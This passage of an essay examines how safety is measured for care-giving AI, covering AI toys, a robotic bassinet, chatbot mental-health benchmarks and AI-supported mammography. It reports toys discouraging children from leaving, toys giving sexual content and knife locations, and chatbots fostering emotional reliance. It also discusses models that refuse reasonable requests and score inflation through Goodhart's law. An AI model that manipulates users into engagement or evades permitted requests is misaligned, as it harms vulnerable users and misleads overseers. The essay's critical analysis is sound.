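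Older children may be harder to confuse. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes research in which children tested what AI toys were and what they could do, sometimes trying to trip them up. However, *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026) cites a study in which children saw such toys as social beings even when the toys responded oddly. Wolfe, Yip and colleagues (2026) ran two sessions with eight children aged 6 to 11 and three toys, including Gabbo, to examine how children understand boundaries and relationships with AI. All of this work is too small and too short to show what happens to children who keep such a toy for years.

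Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children's communication. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that people working in the sector saw a possible role in language but considered friendship inappropriate. About 69% of practitioners said the sector needed more guidance, but the survey was small. If AcademicJobs is right that 39 responded, that is 27 people.

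Goodacre and Gibson recommend that manufacturers test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before the toys go on sale. They also call for clearer privacy policies and for labels that help parents judge whether a toy is suitable. The Childhood Trust, the charity that commissioned the research, adds in *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* that companies supplying language models should give toy developers access only if they can demonstrate ethical design. Another recommendation is that regulators limit how far toys can affirm friendship with young children.

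Improving the toys could make the remaining problem harder to notice. Current language models can easily play along with an imaginary gift, so a later version of Gabbo may well do so. Children would then enjoy the toy more and probably spend longer with it, increasing their exposure to that problem. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) uses the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". By that standard, a toy that invents the whole story can be worse for a child's imagination than one that says nothing, although a shy child might need a few suggestions to get started.

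### What toy testers check

Toy testers traditionally look for hazards such as choking, lead and phthalates (chemicals used to soften plastic). FOX 29's *AI and toxic materials in toys create urgent safety concerns for parents* reports that these hazards persist. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, now tests chatbot toys as well. A passage from its 2025 report, reposted in *AI dangers in toys* (markmgiese, 2025), lists four categories: inappropriate content, addictive design, privacy and parental controls. Two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, so the group's testing covers part of the relationship between child and toy.

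Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of seven toys tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. One, a $120 stuffed panda, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toy could pass a five-minute test but fail after an hour.

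Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after testing Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. More than a quarter of the toys' replies were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). Common Sense Media advises parents to keep the toys away from children under five and to use "extreme caution" with those aged 6 to 13, according to *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (Klein, 2026).

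These are serious faults, and a test that finds them protects children. But counting unsuitable replies does not measure whether a toy helps a child. The reply about following guidelines in the Cambridge study contains nothing sexual, violent or dangerous. A toy that gave it in answer to every remark would score zero unsuitable replies and be useless to a sad child. Child-safety benchmarks for language models also mostly score replies. A manufacturer whose only target is the unsuitable-reply rate has a reason to make the toy evasive.

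Teresa Murray, who co-wrote PIRG's 2025 report, says in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* that parents know right away if a toy breaks but may not know about toxic chemicals or a bad conversation. A developmental effect is even harder to detect, because a parent who heard every conversation might still not recognise it.

### What the new laws restrict

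The European Union's new toy safety regulation entered into force in January 2026, but most of it applies only from August 2030. It tightens limits on harmful chemicals and requires toys to have a digital product passport with safety information. Manufacturers must also consider, where relevant, the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. The older rules did not spell this out. The change gives regulators a reason to ask about more than choking and chemicals. However, no standard test exists for how a toy affects the gradual development of a child's abilities, so a manufacturer could still satisfy a narrow reading of the requirement by testing only the toy's content.

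Two US states have gone further and temporarily banned sales. California's law, signed in September 2026, covers toys with companion chatbots for children under 16 and expires on 1 January 2031. It had not yet taken effect in December, when *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) described the coming pause. *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law therefore targets companionship as well as bad language. A toy that kept no memory of past conversations might fall outside the definition, even if it gave bad answers.

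On 24 November 2026, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on the sale of AI-enabled children's toys. The ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). It takes effect on 22 February 2027, too late for the Christmas market (The Dispute Index, *AI chatbot toy ban*, 2026). Lawmakers also introduced a federal bill, while a Maryland bill to regulate the toys died (Pluribus News, *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*).

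As introduced, the New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) ordered officials to report within four years on whether chatbot toys create emotional dependency, replace human interaction or affect children differently at different stages of development. The evidence available when a toy launches leaves these questions open, but officials will find them hard to answer because shops can't sell the toys.

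In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja's (2026) main objection to California's law is that researchers know very little about how children use AI toys, and that a ban would leave them knowing about as little in 2031. He prefers public scrutiny, citing Kumma, a teddy bear that told PIRG's testers where to find knives and matches. Its maker withdrew it and carried out a safety audit after PIRG published the results.

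The Kumma case is weaker support than it first appears. PIRG found much the same faults in two other toys a year later, so the publicity had corrected one company but not the wider market. Scrutiny also works best on faults that a tester can find in an afternoon. But Hinduja is right about the research gap. Neither the California law nor the New York bill as introduced contains an exception for research, and New York's ban on distributing the toys might stop a university from giving them to families for a trial. Researchers could still study toys that families already own, or work in other states. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the California bill, says the pause gives lawmakers time to modernise the rules. If nobody pays for research during the pause, lawmakers will have to write those rules without knowing how the toys affect children's development.

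### A bassinet that keeps babies on their backs

The SNOO is a robotic bassinet from the American company Happiest Baby. A parent zips the baby into a swaddle and clips the swaddle to the sides of the bassinet, which keeps the baby from rolling over. When microphones pick up crying, the bassinet rocks faster and plays louder white noise. If the crying continues for a few minutes, the bassinet stops and alerts the parent.

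In March 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the Snoo, a robotic bassinet, as a device for keeping sleeping babies on their backs. Sleeping position is a good proxy for safety because babies who sleep on their fronts are more likely to die suddenly. Such deaths in the United States fell by about half after a 1990s campaign persuaded parents to put babies down on their backs.

The authorisation does not establish that the SNOO itself prevents deaths. Roughly one American baby in a thousand dies suddenly and unexpectedly, so a trial would need about 47,000 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the device halved this risk. It was reasonable for the regulator to accept sleeping position as the measure instead. But parents can put a baby on her back in an ordinary cot for free, and very young babies seldom roll over, so the benefit may be small for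 families who already do this.

The authorisation also leaves open how the bassinet affects the soothing that parents would otherwise do. In a 2019 Dutch experiment with 69 babies, Eline Möller and colleagues found that swaddling, sound and movement could calm babies whether a smart crib or a parent supplied them. This is an immediate effect, and a developmental study would also record how often parents picked the baby up, how well they learned to tell hunger from tiredness, and how the baby settled after leaving the bassinet at about six months.

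A baby may be better off if a bassinet does twenty minutes of rocking at night and the mother spends longer playing with the baby the next morning. Exhausted parents sometimes fall asleep on a sofa with a baby in their arms, which is very dangerous, and a mother who has slept may be more patient and talkative the next day. A record of sleeping positions can't show whether she plays with the baby more or whether the baby benefits.

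### When the maker of Moxie closed

Moxie was a small talking robot with an animated face. The American company Embodied made it to help children aged about five to ten practise conversation and handle their feelings, and some parents of autistic children bought it for that purpose. It cost about $800 by late 2024 and relied on the company's servers.

In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round collapsed. The robots would soon stop working, and most customers would not get refunds. Parents posted videos of their children crying as they said goodbye, and the company provided a letter to help families explain what was happening. It later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot through a home computer.

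The videos show that some children were very upset, but families who film such a moment and post it online are probably not typical. Other children may have forgotten Moxie within a week. Nobody seems to have followed up with the children, so there is no good evidence for or against a lasting effect.

Children also lose human companions when babysitters leave or friends move away. But a former babysitter can still visit or call, and her departure doesn't affect thousands of families at once. Testing Moxie's replies, battery and moving parts would not have revealed the risk of losing the robot, because that risk came from the company's finances. The risk was also greatest for the children the robot suited best, since children who ignored Moxie would not grieve its loss.

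### Parents with nobody else to ask

Manufacturers say they have tested their toys in real homes. Curio told CapRadio (*Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children*, 2026) that it worked with about 2,000 families over two years to develop filters, refusals and continuous monitoring. Bondu says it received no reports of unsafe or inappropriate behaviour in 18 months of testing with thousands of families. Home testing is better than testing only in a laboratory, but parents can report only what they notice. AcademicJobs says a Bondu toy exposed 50,000 logs of children's chats, which families could hardly have noticed.

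The companies had enough families to learn much more. Suppose researchers gave one group of children an AI toy and another group an ordinary one, then tested their language two years later on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points. They would need about 390 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, by the standard formula for comparing two averages (2 × 7.85 × 15² / 3²). If each of Curio's families had one child of a suitable age, its test was more than twice as large as necessary and lasted long enough. To run the trial, Curio would have had to assign the toys at random and pay someone independent to test the children.

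The Toy Association, an industry group, opposes moratoriums and prefers further study, according to The Dispute Index. That position would be more persuasive if its members were already paying for long-term trials. Still, if the toys turn out to help, a ban would deprive children of that benefit. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading aloud can find it easier with a robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people.

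Many families also have no adult free to keep a child company. A mother cooking dinner after a shift may have to choose between a talking toy, a tablet and a bored three-year-old beside a hot stove. Advice that conversation with an adult is best for development doesn't help her if no adult is free to talk. One parent in the Cambridge study told the researchers, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." For a mother without other help, the toy may be better than nothing, provided the filters work.

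The Cambridge researchers give parents the usual advice to play alongside their children, talk about what the toy says, and keep it in a shared room. Playing together is sensible, but it takes time she doesn't have, and a parent with that time could also manage without the toy. Keeping the toy in a shared room is easier for her, because she can hear the conversation from the stove and answer if her son says he is sad.

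Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay says in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2025) that AI toys displace the human interaction children need. Half an hour with the toy in this kitchen may displace very little. But a nursery that bought the same toy and then employed one fewer member of staff would displace human care for most of the day, for every child in the room. The toy's rate of unsuitable replies and the nursery's accident book might not change.

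## What safety tests of conversational AI leave out

The rate of unsuitable replies from a talking toy is a simple example of the safety scores that companies publish for chatbots. Producing such a score usually takes four steps:

1. Testers collect prompts, such as messages from people who are thinking of hurting themselves.
2. A language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, answers each prompt.
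3. A grader decides whether each reply breaks a written policy. The grader is often another language model, because people are slower and cost more.
4. The testers report the percentage of acceptable replies.

A model that answers 920 of 1,000 prompts acceptably scores 92%. This method catches known mistakes well. If a chatbot has been giving dieting tips to teenagers with eating disorders, its developer can put the same questions to a new version overnight and see whether it still does. Every model is given the same prompts, so a difference in scores can't come from an unusually difficult group of patients, as it could on the camera wards.

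As with talking toys, a high score can also mean that a model is too evasive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new model, a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, was better than earlier models at resisting attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. But this may be partly because it refused more requests in general, including reasonable ones. OpenAI therefore also counts refusals of harmless requests.

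### ChatGPT's 92%

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% where users showed signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and from 77% to 91% in conversations about self-harm and suicide. It rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

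The choice of conversations probably exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. A new model with as many weaknesses as the old one, but different ones, would do better on a test made from the old one's failures. Similarly, a fall sensor would seem more effective than it is if it were tested only in care homes that had just had an unusually high number of falls.

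OpenAI also estimated how much undesired replies fell in live traffic and asked clinicians to rate replies. The table shows the reduction by each measure. The automated column is calculated from the scores above.

| Conversations about | Automated test | Live traffic | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
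| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, so their ratings aren't a direct check on the other two columns. Still, all nine figures show improvement, and the replies almost certainly got better, though it's less clear by how much. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 97% shows close agreement with OpenAI's policy rather than with clinicians in general.

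By August 2026 OpenAI was also using a more demanding test, in which a program plays a distressed user and adapts to what the chatbot says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these shares of acceptable messages for a new model and the one it replaced:

| | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

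Only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant, but it means unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with real users, and released the model while promising to keep monitoring. The two results may not conflict. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An experiment on 100,000 people would include around 150 such users a week, and could easily miss a change in a rare kind of reply, which the artificial test is designed to catch.

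A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories, while the cheaper GPT-6 models scored about the same as their predecessors. The 92% in 2025 and the 98.1% in 2026 came from different tests, so the increase doesn't measure a year's progress. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its safety reports because it keeps changing the prompts, graders and policies.

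All these scores compare one model with another. A charity that wants to replace a volunteer visitor with a chatbot would need to know how the chatbot compares with the volunteer.

### The widower's sister

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides safety testing into three layers. Capability evaluation tests what a system produces in isolation. Human interaction evaluation tests what happens when people use it. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on institutions and society, some of which appear only when very many people use the system. In the paper's example of misinformation, a capability test can show how often a model produces falsehoods, but only a study of people can show whether anyone believes them.

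Suppose a widower of 80 starts talking to a companion app every evening. A capability test checks whether the app's replies encourage him to prefer it to people. An interaction test checks whether he still rings his sister on Sundays after three months. A systemic test checks whether the council has cut its befriending service because so many people now have the app. Even if every reply he received was acceptable, he could lose both the phone calls and the service.

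Even tests about relationships mostly examine only the replies. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts about companionship, drawing on psychological theory and users' own accounts. They classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. In all four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4), reinforcing replies were much more common. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to check their successors.

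A reply that reinforces companionship is not necessarily harmful. A man may need warmth on the night after a funeral, and reminding him that he is talking to software may be cruel. Kaffee and colleagues accept that emotional support and boundaries both matter to users. But the right balance depends on how the reply affects the person, which the benchmark cannot measure because no person takes part in it.

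In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The improved model replies that it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A clinician might ask the same thing. The question could help the user see why friendships are hard, or it could lead to another hour of conversation with ChatGPT, and a grader can't tell which from the transcript.

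The companion chatbot trials described earlier test interactions, and examining replies alone could not have produced some of their results. For example, when people gave up AI assistants, they saw more of other people, though there may have been nothing wrong with any of the assistants' answers.

### Scores for teenagers

OpenAI published its first separate scores for users under 18 in August 2026. On prompts derived from difficult real conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies met the company's standards for teenagers at these rates:

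| Category | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| Self-harm | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 92.1% |
| Gore | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 80.8% |

A single average, about 90%, would not show that the model failed on nearly one in five of the eating-disorder prompts. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did better in all six categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

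The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Outside testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teenage mode. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, the parent received no alert.

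OpenAI's 98.7% is compatible with the missing alerts because it measures what the model writes, while another part of the product sends the alerts. A girl could get a kind, sensible reply while her parents, relying on the alerts, heard nothing. The tests can also overstate the risk to users, because OpenAI runs them without the product's extra safeguards, which might stop a bad reply from reaching anyone. Both sets of results are mainly about teenagers, so they are weak evidence about a three-year-old with a talking toy.

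### Longer conversations

Testers have made more progress on long conversations than on any other gap. A question about a medicine looks ordinary unless the same person said yesterday that she saw no point in going on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that writes short notes about such warning signs and keeps them for a limited time, so that ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. In tests with self-harm or suicide cases, safe replies improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. Like many of the reductions in falls, these are relative figures given without a baseline.

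In 2026, the research group Transluce independently tested 77 versions of models from several companies in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models did much better than older ones when a crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes did poorly when the user wrote stories or played roles involving suicide. Transluce also studied how the consumer apps differ from the developer versions of the models, which most evaluators test.

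Those conversations averaged about 20 messages. That is a great improvement on a single question, but the widower could get through 20 messages in one short sitting. At 30 exchanges a day, he would have had about 5,400 after six months.

Researchers have also begun to study how people confide in chatbots. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), invented characters gradually disclose more about themselves, and three language models rate each reply on measures taken from INTIMA, including flattery, isolating the user and keeping the user engaged. The models rate each behaviour low, medium or high, and all three chose different levels in only about 1.57% of cases. At least two agreed in the rest, but this figure doesn't show how often all three did. Because the characters are invented, the study can detect replies that encourage isolation but not whether those replies leave people isolated.

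Most of these tests concern emergencies, which are rare in a companion's daily work. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. It also covers topics such as everyday stress and difficult relationships, which are closer to what a lonely person talks about, but it still tests only the AI's replies.

### Two failures in a hundred

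A regular user of a chatbot will eventually encounter failures that barely lower its average score. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with simple puzzles, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. They wrote 544 prompts in 136 groups of four close variants and gave each prompt to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on four tries at all four variants, they averaged 86%.

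Small differences on one try became large ones under the stricter count. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. The same arithmetic applies to companions, but the percentages don't, because the puzzles have nothing to do with safety and Kelly and colleagues chose ones that some model had failed.

Suppose that each of a chatbot's replies has a 98% chance of being acceptable, and that its user has 30 exchanges a day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is

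1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

or 45%. The user should expect a bad reply nearly every other day from a chatbot whose score looks almost perfect.

But failures may not be independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its tries had been independent, it would have got all 16 tries in a group right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time, because it tended to fail the same few prompts repeatedly. A chatbot might similarly handle almost every subject well and one subject badly. The next table compares independent failures with clustered ones for 1,000 users who have 30 exchanges each. At a 98% success rate, those users would get 600 bad replies in total.

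| Pattern | Users with a bad reply | Bad replies per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | About 455 | 1.3 |
| One subject always fails, and 2% of users talk only about it | 20 | 30 |

Suppose two chatbots each score 98% on a safety test. The first gives many people an occasional clumsy answer, which most of them will ignore. Of 1,000 people who use the second, 980 have no complaints and 20 get only bad advice. If the subject is suicide, the second chatbot is far more dangerous. Testers can tell the two apart by repeating each prompt and publishing results by subject.

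Some of OpenAI's other tests use a stricter count. When OpenAI measures resistance to repeated attempts to break a model's rules, the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. In the simulated mental health conversations, the company reports the share of acceptable messages, so a conversation with one dangerous reply in 20 still counts as 95% acceptable. OpenAI could easily also publish the share of conversations with no unacceptable replies.

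The 45% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real chatbot. OpenAI stresses that its tests are deliberately hard and that error rates in ordinary use are different. Those rates are presumably much lower, but even at one failure in 10,000 exchanges, a person who has 30 exchanges a day would have a 67% chance of at least one failure within a year. A human visitor would surely also say something wrong in nearly 11,000 exchanges. The important questions are therefore how bad the worst replies are and whether anybody notices in time to correct them.

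### Does the score measure safety?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues warn that tasks only weakly linked to the quality they are supposed to represent can misdirect research and policy, and they provide a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

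Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, because they have more chances to satisfy the grader's criteria. This is true even if patients find them less useful. OpenAI now adjusts for length, but the adjusted score still fell from 57.0 to 53.2 with GPT-6 Sol, whose answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's. The shorter answers left out details that the graders look for, but they might have been easier for a frightened patient to understand.

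*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two older ideas from the social sciences to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. For an emotional-reliance score, this would require people who use high-scoring chatbots to become less dependent than people who use low-scoring ones. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. Here, the score would have to do more than simply rise with how cold or evasive a chatbot is. To check either, researchers would need to follow users of several chatbots with different scores for a few months.

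The check is especially important when a company trains and tests a model against the same standard. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies, then uses them both to train the model and to track its performance. This is a sensible way to improve replies, but it creates the conditions for Goodhart's law, because the score will rise as the model learns the guides, whether or not they are right about what helps people.

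### Studies that finish too late

Evaluators have good reason to prefer narrow tests, which are cheap, repeatable and comparable across models given the same test. These tests can also be finished before a model's release, when the developer can still fix it, while a year-long study often can't. The comparison in OpenAI's August 2026 report includes GPT-5.3 Instant and three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, all older than the models OpenAI was releasing that day. A year-long study of GPT-5 users that began in October 2025 would have reported on a model that hardly anyone still used. It would also be wrong to delay a better answer to suicidal users for a year to see whether it made them lonelier.

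Replaying real conversations is one of the faster alternatives. A developer takes recent exchanges, has the new model write its own replies, and estimates how often problems will occur after release. OpenAI used this kind of simulation in July 2026 to forecast changes in disallowed content, and again on more than 54,000 coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. The prompts are more typical of real use than deliberately difficult ones. But a recorded user can't react to a new reply, so the method can't show how the reply affects people.

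Measurements after release include real reactions. As OpenAI points out, they can pick up changes in how people use a model, which tests on fixed conversations miss. A company can see from its own records that the widower now talks to the app for two hours instead of one, but not that he has stopped ringing his sister.

To find that out, researchers have to ask him, and two study designs would keep the answer from going out of date. One is to test features that outlast any particular version of a model, such as the warmth and memory that Kirk and colleagues varied. When today's models are gone, companies will still be deciding how warm a model should be and how much it should remember. A result about warmth might not hold for a much more capable model, but researchers could repeat part of the trial to check.

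The other design uses the updates themselves, which companies already try on some users before others. If a company chose those users at random and kept the two groups on different versions for a few months, it could ask both groups how lonely they were and how often they saw other people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the effect of giving up AI assistants for two weeks, would take roughly 1,570 people in each group (2 × 7.85 / 0.1²). Two versions of the same chatbot probably differ by less than that, and detecting half the effect would take about 6,280 people per group. OpenAI says more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so it should be possible to find enough volunteers.

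Running two versions for a few months is also feasible. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, it left the July versions running in its coding tool. A company would need to stop the trial if one version proved dangerous, and should fix any known fault in both versions without waiting for the results. Such fixes would make the comparison slightly less clear, but the results could still come out while people were using the models tested.

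## When one safety number is enough

Some machines, such as smoke alarms, can be fitted without studies like these or questions to the family about loneliness. The number of deaths in house fires is a fair basis for buying a smoke alarm, because the alarm has one job, it doesn't replace a person who sat up all night watching for smoke, and the worst it is likely to do is give a false alarm from cooking.

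The single-number argument can succeed for care-giving AI under similar conditions:

1. The safety metric covers nearly everything the task is for.
2. The harm is grave, and common enough for a reduction to matter.
3. Nobody withdraws human care because of the machine, or there was none to withdraw.
4. Any losses that nobody has measured have a credible upper limit, and the benefit is larger.

The upper limit on losses matters most, and the other conditions mostly help keep losses below the benefit. Suppose a woman lives alone, has nobody to check on her at night, and buys a fall detector. She loses no company by using it and can unplug it if she dislikes it, so the number of falls it detects is nearly all she needs to know. If a care home buys the same detector and cancels its night round, it also needs to know how much the round benefited residents.

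### Reading mammograms in Sweden

AI has passed a demanding test of this kind in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI. The software assigned each woman's images to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but the number of readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2.

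The table combines results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
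| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom readers cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Total readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |

Strictly speaking, the trial needed more than one number, because a radiologist could raise the detection rate by recalling every woman with a faint shadow on her X-ray, or avoid false alarms by recalling nobody. The trial counted both kinds of mistake a radiologist can make, missing a cancer and alarming a healthy woman. It also tested the replacement itself, because the second radiologist had stopped reading most of the images.

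The main outcome was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which a reader had missed. The trial tested for non-inferiority, with a margin of 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't prove that AI reduced these cancers. It does put a credible limit on the harm. Even an 18% rise would mean only about one more such cancer for every 3,200 women.

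In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have harmed anyone) or deaths from breast cancer. Readers with AI found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never become dangerous, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the increase was in the high-grade type, which is reassuring, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers found in the trial suggest a genuine benefit. That may be right, but one reason it gives is that most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which would also be true of overdiagnosed cancers.

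The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with radiologists who had moderate to high experience. Less experienced radiologists might not do as well.

Radiologists could also lose skill if they read half as many images. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is one study with a weak design, but the worry is reasonable. If radiologists in breast screening lost skill, more cancers would appear between screenings, and a programme could detect the increase by continuing to count them.

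### Reading an image and keeping someone company

A woman who has a mammogram wants the right answer. She isn't in the room when the two radiologists read it, and she would be no better off if a kind person had looked at it for longer. Many mistakes also come to light later, when a biopsy comes back clear or a cancer appears within two years. The radiologists may not miss the work much either. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes reading mammograms as a repetitive task involving hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

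Keeping someone company has no right answer that another person could have supplied. When a visitor sits with a widower, the visit itself is a large part of what he wants, and nothing that happens two years later will show whether their conversation was correct. Researchers can time the visit or ask about his mood afterwards, but each measure covers only part of the visit's purpose.

Many care tasks fall somewhere in between. One way to place them is to ask whether the resident would mind if a stranger in another building did the task perfectly. On the night round, for example, she probably wouldn't mind the stranger checking her tablets against her prescription, but she might well mind the stranger saying goodnight.

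Breast cancer is serious, but few women at any one screening have it. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, or one more for every 700 women. AI-supported reading is still attractive because the other 699 lose almost nothing. How common a harm must be to justify using AI therefore depends on how much everyone else gives up.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a home has *N* residents, a fraction *p* of them would be injured each year, and a monitoring system cuts injuries by a fraction *r*. Let *V* be the value of avoiding one injury and *L* the average loss per resident from having the system. The benefit is *N* × *p* × *r* × *V* and the loss is *N* × *L*. The number of residents cancels out, so the system is worth having only if

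*L* < *p* × *r* × *V*

If 5 residents in 100 are injured a year and the system cuts this by 40%, then *p* × *r* is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. Two residents avoid an injury, but all 100 bear any loss, so the average loss must be less than one fiftieth of the value of avoiding an injury.

The same 40% permits very different losses in different homes:

| Injured per 100 residents a year | Injuries avoided | Average loss must be below |
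|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1/250 of an injury avoided |
| 5 | 2 | 1/50 |
| 25 | 10 | 1/10 |

The sixty-resident home in the first example, where 15 people had a night-time injury, belongs in the bottom row. Real rates depend on which harm is counted. Gerasimaviciute, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Osteoporosis-related characteristics in care home residents in England*, found 28.4 hip fractures a year per 1,000 residents. Cutting those fractures by 40% would justify an average yearly loss per resident of up to 1/88 of the value of avoiding one hip fracture.

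Falls are far more common than broken hips. *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real-Time Data Collection* (Gertner, Dvir and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,249 falls a year per 1,000 residents, although half of the residents were selected because they had fallen. At that rate, a 40% cut avoids 50 falls a year per 100 residents, so the average loss per resident could be as high as half the value of avoiding a fall before it outweighed the benefit. But only 2.5% of the falls with a recorded severity caused a major injury, so avoiding an average fall is worth much less than avoiding a broken hip. A manager who quotes the fall rate while picturing a hip fracture will therefore overestimate the benefit.

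Doctors have a version of this rule for drugs with side effects. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001), in *When should an effective treatment be used?*, rearrange it to find the lowest risk at which treatment is justified, which in the notation above is *L* / (*r* × *V*). If the loss is a hundredth of the value of avoiding an injury, a system that cuts injuries by 40% is worth having only for residents whose yearly risk is above 2.5%. A woman with a 10% risk should have the sensor and her neighbour with a 1% risk should not, even though the sensors reduce injuries in the home where they both live.

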